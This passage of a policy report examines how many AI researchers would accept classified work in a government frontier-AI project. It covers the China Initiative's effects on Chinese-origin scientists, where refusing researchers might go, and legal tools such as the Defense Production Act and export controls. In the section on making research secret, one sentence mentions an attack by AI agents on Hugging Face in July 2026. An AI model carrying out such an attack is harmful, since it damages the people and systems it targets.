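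These cases suggest that most researchers accept secrecy about products and methods but that some resist it when it stops them from warning the public. In 2024, according to The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk to anyone but their employers. Six of them signed anonymously. A clearance would sharpen this conflict, because cleared employees can take a complaint to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but not to a journalist. This would probably matter most to safety researchers, many of whom took their jobs because they worry about what the models might do.

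Company secrecy is also easier to leave behind than government secrecy. It doesn't cover researchers' holidays or friendships abroad, and most of what they know will be out of date within a few years. Many people who put up with company secrecy could therefore refuse classified work, even for the same pay.

### How far opinions predict behavior

More people tend to sign petitions than would quit. At Google in 2018, about 4,000 people signed a petition and about a dozen resigned. Few resignations became public in the much larger dispute of 2026. Similarly, when respondents to the 2020 survey read about a battlefield contract, their most common reaction was to avoid working on the project themselves, and resigning was among the rarest.

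If all of a company's frontier models were classified, researchers who now avoid military projects could no longer quietly decline them and continue doing frontier work there. They would have to seek a clearance, move to less advanced work or leave. Low resignation rates from a time when people could decline are weak evidence of what they would do then. A government project would face a different problem because researchers would have to choose to join it. People who dislike a change often stay in a job out of habit, but a project that needed them to move could not rely on that.

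A crisis might also change fewer minds than advocates expect. In the 2020 survey, 40 percent of people who already felt positive about Pentagon work said a greater foreign threat would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9 percent of those with negative views. An actual attack would affect people more than a survey question, and nearly everyone stayed at Los Alamos, but the survey suggests that a threat would mostly persuade researchers already inclined to join. The type of work mattered more to skeptics, 45 percent of whom said they would be more willing if the project were administrative or didn't involve combat.

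The staffing formula can use the survey's results, as long as the answers are not treated as forecasts. In the original example, 450 of the 1,000 researchers were eligible and passed vetting. Of those, 189 would join if they responded as people did to the headset contract, and 387 would join if they responded as people did to the American disaster relief contract. The project's purpose could therefore double its staff, even before any difference in pay or location.

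The companies that run models on classified networks presumably have better evidence, such as how many employees they asked to seek clearances, how many refused and why. None appears to have published it.

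## What the China Initiative did to scientists of Chinese origin

From November 2018 to February 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage that came to include many prosecutions of professors over grant paperwork. Scientists of Chinese origin had to decide whether to keep working with a government that suspected some of them of spying. Their reaction is relevant to w, the share of eligible researchers who would accept classified work, because some of those affected were US citizens whom the government could have cleared.

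### From trade secrets to grant forms

According to the Department of Justice (2021), the program's aims were to prioritize trade secret theft cases, pursue unregistered agents of the Chinese government, help protect supply chains and develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers in universities, laboratories and the defense industry whom China had drawn into passing on technology. The department said that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. That figure counts accusations, so it partly reflects where investigators chose to look.

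Prosecutors had a reason to look at universities. In 2008 China started the Thousand Talents Program to persuade scientists abroad to bring their research to China. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, calls economic espionage a significant aspect of the program. But joining a talent program isn't necessarily a crime. American agencies ask grant applicants to list their other positions and funding, so an investigation of suspected spying could end in a false-statement charge against a scientist who had deliberately left out a Chinese post.

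### Counting the cases

The Justice Department never published a count of the program's cases, so outsiders counted the ones on its web page. APA Justice, a group that campaigns for Asian American scientists, found 71 prosecutions there in June 2021 and identified 24 scientists among the defendants (*Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*). Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Caught in the Crossfire* that the program openly investigated about 150 academic scientists.

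MIT Technology Review published a database of 77 cases in December 2021. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted, though some of the others were hackers in China whom American courts are unlikely to try. Bloomberg analyzed 50 indictments and found that 38 percent charged academics with hiding ties to Chinese universities, while only 20 percent alleged economic espionage, according to the South China Morning Post. None of those academics was charged with spying, and almost half of their cases had already collapsed.

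In emails from November 2021 that the Department of Justice later released, a former spokesman described a call with an MIT Technology Review reporter. She kept pointing out that only 17 of the 75 cases on the web page were for economic espionage. He told her that the program was never limited to that charge, which matches its stated aims.

Press officers then revised the page. They removed cases that had ended in dismissal or acquittal, along with a turtle-trafficking case that had nothing to do with the Chinese government. The original press releases stayed online with a note on the outcome. Anyone who calculates a conviction rate from the revised page will overstate the program's success.

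### Chen, Hu and Lieber

Gang Chen, a Chinese-born US citizen, had led MIT's mechanical engineering department. Federal agents arrested him on January 14, 2021, and a grand jury indicted him over contracts, appointments and awards in China that he had not disclosed to the Energy Department. MIT paid for his defense, and close to 200 people signed a colleague's letter supporting him within a week, according to The Wire China. His laboratory closed and his research group broke up. A judge dismissed the case a year later, after prosecutors concluded they could not sustain the charges (Thomas 2022). Press reports at the time said Energy Department officials had told prosecutors the missing information would not have affected his grant.

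Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was a Chinese-born Canadian citizen. In 2020 prosecutors accused him of hiding a post at a Beijing university while he worked on research for NASA, which Congress has barred from funding joint projects with China. At the trial an FBI agent admitted using false information to put Hu on the no-fly list, according to local press reports. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu, finding no evidence that he had meant to defraud NASA. The Justice Department said it respected the decision but was "disappointed with the result". The university, which had fired Hu, later gave him his job back.

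Charles Lieber, the former chair of Harvard's chemistry department, is not of Chinese origin. A jury convicted him in December 2021 of lying to federal authorities about his part in the Thousand Talents Program and of tax offenses involving income from a university in Wuhan. He had spent two days in jail after his arrest, and the judge added six months of home confinement. Despite his conviction, he took a post in China in 2025, at Tsinghua University's Shenzhen campus. Emily Weinstein, then an analyst at Georgetown University, had argued that treating cases like his as espionage "does more harm than good", according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart*.

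In July 2021 the Justice Department dropped charges against several visiting researchers whom it had accused of hiding ties to the Chinese military. Law360's *'Overheated'* reports that litigation documents revealed disagreement inside the FBI over whether to bring the cases, and doubts about whether the scientists had broken the law.

### Fear, grants and research output

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They did so on behalf of the Asian American Scholar Forum, which formed in response to Chen's arrest. PNAS, the journal of the National Academy of Sciences, published the study in 2023.

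| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Want to contribute to US leadership in science and technology | 89% |
| Do not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worry about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Have thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Have had a federal grant and now want to avoid applying | 45% |

Of the 445 people who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84 percent feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. Engineers and computer scientists were much more likely than others to consider avoiding grants.

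The sample was not random, because there is no list of such scientists to draw from. The researchers warn that people with strong feelings were probably more likely to respond, and that respondents may have exaggerated the harm. Thinking about leaving is also much easier than leaving. The 89 percent who want to contribute to American science are as relevant to a classified project as the 61 percent who have considered leaving, and many people must have given both answers.

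*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examines what scientists did during a related campaign by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. In 2018 the NIH began asking universities about undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 these inquiries involved at least 214 scientists, and about 90 percent of the cases concerned China.

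The study compared 35,140 US life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. It followed both groups from 2015 to 2021. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese co-authors published 2.1 percent fewer papers in the main medical database than expected from the other group's record, and citations to their papers there fell by 10.1 percent. The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic. Citations may have fallen because the work got worse or because other scientists became less willing to cite it, and the data can't separate the two.

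Few of the scientists whose output suffered were under investigation. Researchers with Chinese co-authors outnumbered scientists under investigation by more than 160 to one. Some of the 12 scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed had given up joint projects in China that were still legal, because they thought any reporting mistake could bring scrutiny. In the larger sample, Asian and non-Asian scientists with Chinese co-authors lost about the same share of citations overall, though Asian scientists lost more on NIH-funded work.

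### How many people left because of the program

SCCEI, a Stanford University center on China's economy, summarizes the PNAS study in *Reverse Brain Drain?*. Xie and colleagues searched a database of scientific papers for people with Chinese surnames who first published from a US institution and later from one abroad. They found 19,955 such moves between 2010 and 2021. The yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621, and the share going to mainland China and Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent. Departures increased by 75 percent after the China Initiative began.

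If the 75 percent increase is from 2018 to 2021, about 1,500 people left in 2018. Departures had grown by an average of 6.6 percent a year since 2010, and at that rate about 1,800 people would have left in 2021, about 800 fewer than actually did. If departures would otherwise have stayed at their 2018 level, the excess was about 1,100. Several other things also changed after 2018, and both estimates include their effects.

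China was spending more on science and offering returning researchers prestige, money and good collaborators. The preprint of the study shows that by 2018, returns to China had already reached three to five times their 2005–2010 level, depending on the field and the scientist's seniority. The pandemic disrupted laboratories in both countries and brought hostility. In the survey, 83 percent of respondents said someone had insulted them outside work in the past year. From 2020 the United States also refused visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to military universities. But China nearly closed its borders in 2020, which probably kept some people from moving and could hide part of the program's effect.

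The method has problems. Scientists who move usually don't publish from their new address until a year or more later, so some of the departures recorded in 2019 must reflect decisions made before the program began. Surnames are also only a rough guide to origin. Because the count covers only people with Chinese surnames, it can't show whether Indian or European scientists were also leaving at a higher rate.

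Jia and colleagues did have a comparison group and found "suggestive evidence" that scientists with Chinese co-authors became more likely to leave after 2018, though few in either group moved. The program therefore probably caused some of the rise, perhaps a few hundred departures in 2021, but that number is a judgment. Xie and colleagues stress that the scientists who returned to China were a very small part of the Chinese-American scientific workforce.

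AI researchers are mostly missing from this evidence. The NIH study covers life scientists, the survey covers university staff, and publication records miss company engineers who no longer publish. Nobody appears to have repeated either study among the staff of frontier AI companies. The best-known case is Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher who left the University of California, Los Angeles, and now leads Peking University's institute for AI. When he decided to return, a widely shared Chinese article thanked Donald Trump for sending him home. The article shows how people in China explained the move, but Zhu had other reasons to accept an institute of his own.

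### The case for the program

The strongest argument for the China Initiative is its convictions for spying and theft. The Justice Department's page lists Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer whom a jury convicted in November 2021 of attempting to steal trade secrets, and Xiaorong You, convicted of economic espionage in April 2021. It also lists a scientist who took information worth more than $1 billion from an American petroleum company. A former CIA officer was sentenced to 19 years for conspiring to pass defense information to China. Some academic cases were serious too. A rheumatology professor in Ohio got 37 months for false statements in a research fraud scheme and had to pay the NIH more than $3.4 million.

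Most of the clear cases of theft came from companies, hospitals and government agencies. Frontier AI researchers also work at companies and handle trade secrets, as did the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026. A prosecutor could reasonably conclude that the program was justified in industry but not in universities.

Matthew Olsen, who led the department's national security division, ended the program on February 23, 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said he believed that real security concerns had driven the cases. But he said that by grouping them under one label, the department had helped create a harmful perception that it applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He promised that his division would supervise academic cases closely, and that prosecutors would look for evidence of intent and a connection to national security.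 If a scientist voluntarily corrected an earlier omission, that would count against prosecuting them.

Olsen also described Chinese government pressure on families. In one case, prosecutors said Chinese agents had brought a man's elderly father over to warn the son that his relatives would suffer if he didn't return to China. Clearance adjudicators worry about this kind of threat when an applicant's parents live in China, and a researcher may worry about it too.

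Republican senators objected within days. In a letter to Olsen, Senator Grassley (2022) pointed out that the department itself described China as the main source of espionage investigations.

*Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* suggests that the perception Olsen described had some basis even before the program existed. The study examined 136 cases brought under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015, with 187 defendants. By its measure, Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely to be innocent as defendants of other races. The study allows that the difference could reflect bias or have a benign explanation.

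### Attempts to bring it back

The House of Representatives passed a bill to re-create the China Initiative in September 2024, but the Senate didn't take it up. Supporters then tried to include similar language in the fiscal 2026 spending bill. Lawmakers removed it after 82 groups objected (Samson 2026, *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have revived the program.

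However, the department can open investigations without Congress. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Gang Chen, told a panel in June 2026 that he was seeing a "large uptick" in federal and state inquiries into researchers with links to China, including home searches and stops at the border. *'China Initiative 2.0'* (Seth, 2026) reports that, by Fisher's account, most had not led to charges. Fisher hears from people who need a defense lawyer, so his impression is weak evidence of how common investigations are. But it does suggest that the fear Xie and colleagues measured in 2022 could return without a program like the China Initiative.

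Concern in Congress has since turned to AI companies. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

Other proposals, such as the GATE Act, would exclude people by rule. Senators Mike Lee and Tom Cotton introduced the bill in March 2025 to address Chinese nationals' access to the national laboratories. It has stalled in committee, and the senators blame Democrats. Their June letter to the Energy Department, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*, cites about 2,100 Chinese nationals formally employed at the laboratories and 1,300 on long research assignments in fiscal 2025. One of their questions assumes that Chinese law obliges every Chinese citizen to help the intelligence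 services on demand, a standard under which no background check could clear any of them.

### What would be different in a classified AI project

A clearance rule would treat researchers more fairly than the China Initiative did in one important way. Everyone knows in advance that non-citizens are normally ineligible, and nobody goes to prison for being ineligible. Employees who are denied a clearance have a right to reasons and an appeal, and the denial normally stays private. Under the China Initiative, federal agents arrested Chen and Hu, and the Justice Department publicly announced the accusations before any court had tested them.

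But the rule would affect many more people than the roughly two dozen academics the China Initiative charged in a little over three years. If a company classified the work of 1,000 researchers and 60 percent were citizens, 400 would lose access to it at once. Most would presumably take that less personally than an arrest, but they would still have to find other work.

Academics also had little choice about dealing with the government. Of the survey respondents who planned to keep applying for federal grants, 95 percent said their research relied on that funding. AI researchers at companies don't need federal money, so they could turn down a clearance without harming their work, as long as frontier research remained open to people without one.

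Scientists who fear grant forms would fear clearance forms almost as much. Clearance applicants must disclose far more about foreign relatives, contacts and travel than grant applicants do, and a deliberate lie on the questionnaire is a crime. In one China Initiative case, a jury convicted Fan Yang in 2021 of conspiracy and of lying during background investigations for a security clearance. An honest mistake is not a crime, but Chen's case gives applicants little reason to rely on that. A classified project could reduce the fear by adopting Olsen's policy and letting researchers correct their forms without being prosecuted.

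The survey's 45 percent can be used to estimate roughly how many researchers the project might lose this way. In the earlier example, 450 researchers were eligible and passed vetting, and 270 of them joined. Suppose 120 of the 450 were of Chinese origin. At the same rate, 72 of them would join, but if 45 percent of those 72 stayed away, the project would lose about 32 people and have 238. The citizenship rule causes a larger loss, but these 32 would be people the government had already investigated and decided to trust.

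Researchers would also have to consider how later officials might treat what they disclose now. Before 2018, agencies rarely enforced the rules on reporting foreign ties, and many professors listed their Chinese appointments carelessly or left them out. The government later prosecuted some of them over forms they had filled in years earlier. A researcher who applies for a clearance in 2027 would give the government a much longer record of foreign ties than those forms did.

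## Where researchers who refuse could go

A classified project would lose the labor of researchers who turned down a clearance or couldn't get one. Some might simply retire, but those who joined a competitor abroad might also take what they know with them. The government has limited legal means of preventing either outcome.

### New private laboratories

For a researcher in California, the easiest move is to a "neolab", a young company that does long-term AI research before it has much to sell. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count The Economist had published by October 2026, which found 29 neolabs founded in two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised $8 billion and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab $2 billion.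 If the total includes both, the other 27 had raised an average of about $480 million each.

Investors give larger figures. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* puts the total at more than 40 laboratories and $40 billion over three years. Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026) reproduces a report by the venture firm Leonis Capital, which counted 119 laboratories and $94.3 billion since 2024, including robotics and scientific discovery companies. Both firms invest in such companies, so The Economist's count is safer to use.

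Senior researchers are willing to leave for new labs. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, and three colleagues left in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.2 billion in its first round and received thousands of job applications in 24 hours. But by December it had only 43 staff. Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million with fewer than 30 employees, according to The Next Web (2026). If each of the 29 neolabs employed 40 people, they would have about 1,160 jobs, most of them already filled. They could hire some of the 730 people who didn't join in the earlier staffing example, but probably not all.

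Neolabs also depend on other companies for computing power. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) argues that frontier work needs so much of it that companies like Google, Microsoft and Meta have the advantage. Alphabet, Google's parent, will be Discovery Loop's first computing supplier and also made a small investment in it, according to Newmoney's *Discovery Loop*. A national project that took over Alphabet's best data centers could therefore leave Dean's company short of chips, even if it did not target the company. The neolabs could not easily build their own data centers, because their $23 billion is less than 8 percent of the $300 billion that Harris and Harris expected the largest cloud companies to spend on infrastructure in 2025 alone.

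Some researchers who refuse may need fewer chips. Ámbito's *Neolabs* describes Flapping Airplanes, which raised $1 billion to find ways to train models with less data and computing power. If it succeeded, the government would find it much harder to limit outside research by controlling chips.

### Universities and open models

A university would let researchers publish and keep their foreign collaborators, but it would pay them much less and give them far fewer chips. In 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to open models built by the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. That is one of the larger public investments of its kind, but only about an eighth of Discovery Loop's first round.

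Newmoney reports that many scientists who leave the big technology companies now turn to open models, which anyone can download. A researcher who stays in the United States to work for the public good and publishes a new training method still gives it to laboratories in Beijing at the same time as everyone else. This is usually legal because export rules generally don't apply to published information. Former employees still can't publish a company's trade secrets, but ideas they have after leaving are their own.

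### Allied countries

Non-citizens might have to decide quickly. Holders of the most common skilled-work visas generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. If a company classified its models and had no other work for its foreign researchers, some would be looking for jobs abroad within weeks.

Several allied governments are recruiting researchers. In 2025 Britain created a £54 million Global Talent Fund to attract 60 to 80 researchers and team members over five years. That is £675,000 to £900,000 per person, including the cost of their research. Canada announced up to C$1.7 billion to bring in more than 1,000 researchers, and the European Union set aside €500 million for 2025 to 2027. These programs mainly serve universities, and all pay far less than the companies do. They would appeal most to researchers who already wanted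 to return to academia.

The London offices of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are a stronger attraction, because researchers who moved there could keep their employer and perhaps their pay. But if the company's models became classified, the London staff would lose access to them unless the American and British governments ran the project jointly or Britain cleared the staff. Managers would have to give them separate, less advanced work, and some would leave to start their own companies.

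Researchers who refuse could raise money without going to California. David Silver, who led the team behind DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, left the company and runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. According to Fortune (2026), British company records show that he became a director in January 2026. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raised about $1 billion in March for AMI Labs, which is based in Paris.

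Researchers who leave a London employer can wait longer to join a competitor than those who leave one in San Francisco. English courts enforce reasonable non-compete terms, and press reports in 2025 described Google DeepMind paying some British staff not to work for competitors for up to a year.

### The Gulf states

Gulf governments can offer researchers state money and new data centers. HUMAIN, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in 2025 to develop data centers, cloud services and AI models, aims to attract top talent (Mint, 2026). The United Arab Emirates has a university devoted to AI and a state-backed institute that releases its own open models.

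The messages urging Abdulrahman Alfozan to join a Saudi AI initiative are the best-documented attempt to recruit an employee of a frontier company. He is Saudi and was being asked to come home, so his case is weak evidence of whether a Canadian or an Indian would go.

Washington has more influence over this destination than over most, because Gulf data centers rely on American chips that need export licenses. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, or their equivalent, each for HUMAIN and G42, an Emirati company. The department could make future approvals depend on whom these companies hire or how they protect what new employees know.

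### China

Qiming is the best-known successor to the Thousand Talents Program. Press reports in 2023 described signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000), less than Alfozan earned at OpenAI in a year. Just Security notes that Beijing has also pursued leading researchers with no ties to China, and that President Xi Jinping has set 2035 as the target date for China to gain an advantage in the competition for talent.

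Chinese companies probably attract more frontier researchers than the government program does. Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, moved to ByteDance in early 2025 to lead its basic AI research. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI, and in December 2025 Tencent named him its chief AI scientist. Both got much more authority than they had in their previous jobs. These are only two cases, and nobody appears to publish a count of such moves.

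Another researcher with the same name in English, Shunyu Yao, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, partly because he objected to Anthropic's public statements about China. He could protest by moving to a competitor. If the leading companies merged into a classified project, a Chinese citizen in his position would be ineligible to stay and might find similar work on a similar scale only at a laboratory in China.

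Researchers also have reasons not to move to China. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and Chinese authorities have reportedly restricted foreign travel by some AI researchers, so anyone who moved there might find it hard to leave. But even a few departures could matter. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 researchers were Chinese citizens. If one in twenty of them went home, partly because of a clearance rule, ten people would take recent knowledge of American training methods with them.

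### Retirement

Many researchers could stop working. According to Fortune (2026), Google has had to let some star researchers' stock options vest faster to keep rivals from luring them away. The same article suggests that share offerings by Anthropic and OpenAI could bring "generational wealth," beyond merely being rich. Employees usually can't sell their shares for about six months after a company goes public, so a project announced soon after that period ended would reach them when they could best afford to leave.

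According to the same article, money probably doesn't explain why two prominent researchers, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, left Google. Shazeer was probably already worth many millions, and he changed jobs instead of retiring. Most people at the very top of the field seem to want to keep working, so retirement is probably a bigger risk among the well-paid engineers just below them.

### Compelling researchers to work

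The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. An employer can sometimes sue a worker who breaks a contract, but courts won't order that person back to work.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets a president make companies accept defense orders they don't want and put them ahead of other business. But the text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Priority in contracts and orders*, covers contracts "other than contracts of employment", so a president could order Anthropic to do a job but could not order its researchers to stay and do it. Even the order to the company would be legally uncertain. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026. The industrial policy lawyer Joel Dodge pointed out that no government had used it to force a company to make a product that the company considered unsafe, according to AP's *What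 to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

Military conscription is the main exception. The Supreme Court ruled in 1918 that a draft is not involuntary servitude, and in 1950 Congress passed a law specifically to draft doctors and dentists. Congress could in principle do the same to AI researchers. People on temporary work visas don't have to register for the draft, so a draft modeled on current rules would miss many foreign researchers.

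### Controlling the computers

The government could more easily restrict the machines that researchers need. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026, first published by Lawfare) describes two powers in Title I of the Act. One lets the government go ahead of other customers for a company's services. The other lets the president "allocate" materials, services and facilities (Justia, *Priority in contracts and orders*, 2018).

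In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests that a project could use the allocation power to take so much computing capacity that nobody outside it could train a frontier model, even if Congress did not ban private research and the government did not buy the companies. She adds that experts dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argued that the Act allows the government to obtain AI chips for a public cloud, which is a much smaller step than taking nearly all of them.

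According to the law firm Jones Walker, the allocation power has gone largely untested since the Korean War. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* suggests it might be better saved for an emergency. But in March 2026 the Energy Department used Title I to order the oil company Sable to prioritize and allocate space on a California pipeline. The Roosevelt Institute (2026) reports that oil was flowing within days, for the first time in more than a decade. California sued Sable for trespassing on state property, and Sable sued for a ruling that the order freed it from state law. Sable evidently welcomed the order, whereas a cloud provider told to drop its paying customers would be more likely to fight in court. Even then, the order would probably take effect before a judge ruled.

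If the government did restrict computing power, neolabs and universities would keep their staff but couldn't train the largest models. Some of their researchers might then join the project. Others would go abroad, where the government can't use the Act to allocate a foreign company's chips.

### Restricting what researchers do with their knowledge

Export law covers spoken explanations as well as files. If the government put export controls on a training method, an American who explained it to a colleague in Shanghai would need a license. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) counts export rules and the Defense Production Act among the most promising powers already available, but concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need a new law.

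The government has restricted people's work this way before. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring "US persons", including green-card holders, to get a license before supporting advanced chip production in China. Some American engineers and executives there stopped work or resigned. A similar rule for frontier AI could keep US citizens from joining ByteDance or Tencent. But it would not reach a Chinese citizen who had worked in California on a temporary visa and gone home, and clearance rules exclude such people first.

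The other tools are narrower:

- **Patent secrecy orders.** Under a 1951 law the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, and more than 6,000 such orders are in force. An AI company can avoid them by not applying for a patent, and most training methods are trade secrets anyway.
- **Non-compete terms.** California doesn't enforce them, but Congress could override that rule for classified work. It has already barred former holders of certain intelligence posts from working for foreign governments for a period after they leave.
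- **Passports.** The Supreme Court let the State Department revoke the passport of a former CIA officer in 1981 because his activities abroad endangered national security. This would stop few foreign researchers, who travel on their own countries' passports.

### Making private AI research secret

Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapons information is "born secret". If Congress extended that rule to frontier AI, anyone without a clearance would have to stop doing the research, whether at a neolab, a university or one of the five companies.

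Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think such a law is possible but would face a serious First Amendment challenge. A rule that forbids people to publish their own research is a prior restraint, meaning the government stops speech before it happens. Courts presume these restraints are unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. Mark and Scher also expect courts to require that Congress, not an agency, create the scheme.

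Only one court has directly tested the nuclear rule. In 1979, a federal judge blocked The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives the government a better example, but it was far less destructive than a hydrogen bomb would be.

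They believe the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not model weights, which serve as instructions to a machine. The government would therefore have a better chance of stopping a researcher from releasing a model than from explaining how to train one. The explanation is usually more valuable to someone who leaves, since taking the weights is already theft.

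Congress would also have trouble defining what counts as secret. Nuclear weapon designs have few civilian uses, but methods for training frontier models also improve translation and customer service software. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have published some of their methods, so a broad definition could forbid Americans from discussing work that anyone in China can read. Companies might also demand compensation, because the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property that the government can't take without paying.

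Such a law would greatly raise w, the share of eligible researchers who would accept classified work, because those who refused could no longer do the same research in the United States. Non-citizens could not do frontier work in the country at all. Closing the private laboratories would therefore bring more citizens into the project and send more foreigners abroad.

### How quickly the knowledge ages

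Knowledge of training methods loses value quickly. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the field, estimated that better algorithms were halving the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the best method available when a researcher left would need about 2.8 times as much computing power as the newest one after one year and eight times as much after two.

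A researcher's knowledge is useful to a rival for roughly as long as the rival is behind. If the American lead is seven months, as jhallard estimates, a researcher who waited that long before joining a Chinese company would mostly bring methods the company had already discovered. A paid year away from competitors would therefore be more useful than it sounds. The year would help less if the classified project pulled further ahead, though researchers who had never joined the project would not know its newer methods.

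The table compares the destinations on two other points. The entries are judgments, and individual researchers could easily prove them wrong.

| Destination | How knowledge could reach China | Could the researcher return in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| New US laboratory | Theft or leaks, with weaker security than at a large company | Yes, within days |
| University or open-model group | Publication | Yes, within days |
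| Allied country | Later job changes, theft or publication | Probably, with that government's help |
| Gulf state | Partnerships with Chinese companies, or later job changes | Perhaps |
| China | Directly | Almost certainly not |
| Retirement | Conversation | Yes, but out of practice after a year or two |

Skill and judgment stay useful longer than any single method. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, is the classic example. In 1950 American officials withdrew his clearance because they suspected him of being a Communist, and he tried to return to China. The government detained him and then restricted his movements for five years, partly, historians say, so that his knowledge would go out of date. He left in 1955 and led the development of China's missiles. Few American secrets from 1950 would have helped him much by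 then, but he still knew how to choose the right problems and organize a team to solve them. ByteDance and Tencent hired Wu and Yao to do the same kind of work.

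## Companies, federally funded centers and national laboratories as employers

How many researchers leave also depends on who would employ those who stay. The government has three established ways to get classified research done outside its own agencies. It can hire a company as a contractor. It can sponsor a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which a university, nonprofit or company runs under a long-term contract. Or it can use a national laboratory, which the government owns and a contractor manages.

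Sixteen of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). A national laboratory has its own land, supercomputers and thousands of staff, while most other FFRDCs are smaller employers that mainly supply expertise.

| | Contractor | FFRDC | National laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The AI company or its subsidiary | Usually a university or nonprofit | A company formed to run the laboratory |
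| Pay | Company salary and shares | Salary only | Salary only, with federal approval of pay plans |
| Non-citizens | Unclassified work | Few posts | Unclassified work, with limits by country at three laboratories |
| Before secret work starts | Clear the company, the premises and each person | Clear each person | Clear each person |
| Uncleared colleagues | In separate rooms or buildings | Few | Outside the fence |

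### Clearing a company

A company can't apply for a facility clearance on its own, just as a person can't apply for a personal one. An agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it for classified work. According to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a post on the ClearedJobs.Net blog, officials often reject sponsorships because the company has no obvious need for classified access. A frontier company therefore couldn't get its research unit cleared as a precaution. Companies that run models on classified networks presumably have a cleared unit already, but that unit may be legally separate from the one that trains models.

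A few managers besides the top executive need clearances. The company can keep its other directors and executives by formally excluding them from classified information. If its head of research were a Canadian citizen, he could stay in his post but couldn't see the classified work he was supposed to direct.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) publishes no average time for a facility clearance. ISI Defense's *The Facility Clearance Bottleneck* puts it at 120 to 180 days or more and attributes the length to paperwork mistakes, though the firm sells help with that paperwork. DCSA (2026) aims to vet 90 percent of companies within 14 days of receiving their documents and the rest within 30. It wants the computer system for this plan fully in use by the end of September 2027.

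If the company's clearance took 150 days and its researchers' clearances then took the average 243 days, the researchers would start classified work about 13 months after sponsorship. An interim clearance for the company could let the two steps overlap.

Defense contractors have long kept secret teams within their companies. Lockheed's Skunk Works built the first stealth fighter this way, while most Lockheed engineers worked on other aircraft and knew nothing about it. The arrangement suits a company whose projects are separate, but AI researchers often share code, computers and internal models, so an AI company would have to divide those before it could seal off a secret team.

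Contractors can pay their staff as much as they like, but on contracts that repay a company's costs, federal law limited reimbursement to $671,000 per employee in 2025. Agency heads can make exceptions for scientists and engineers with skills the government needs. The government also generally doesn't reimburse pay that depends on a rising share price. These limits matter little when an agency buys finished models at a commercial price. If the government instead reimbursed the cost of training models, investors would have to cover much of the best researchers' pay.

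### Foreign owners and Gulf investors

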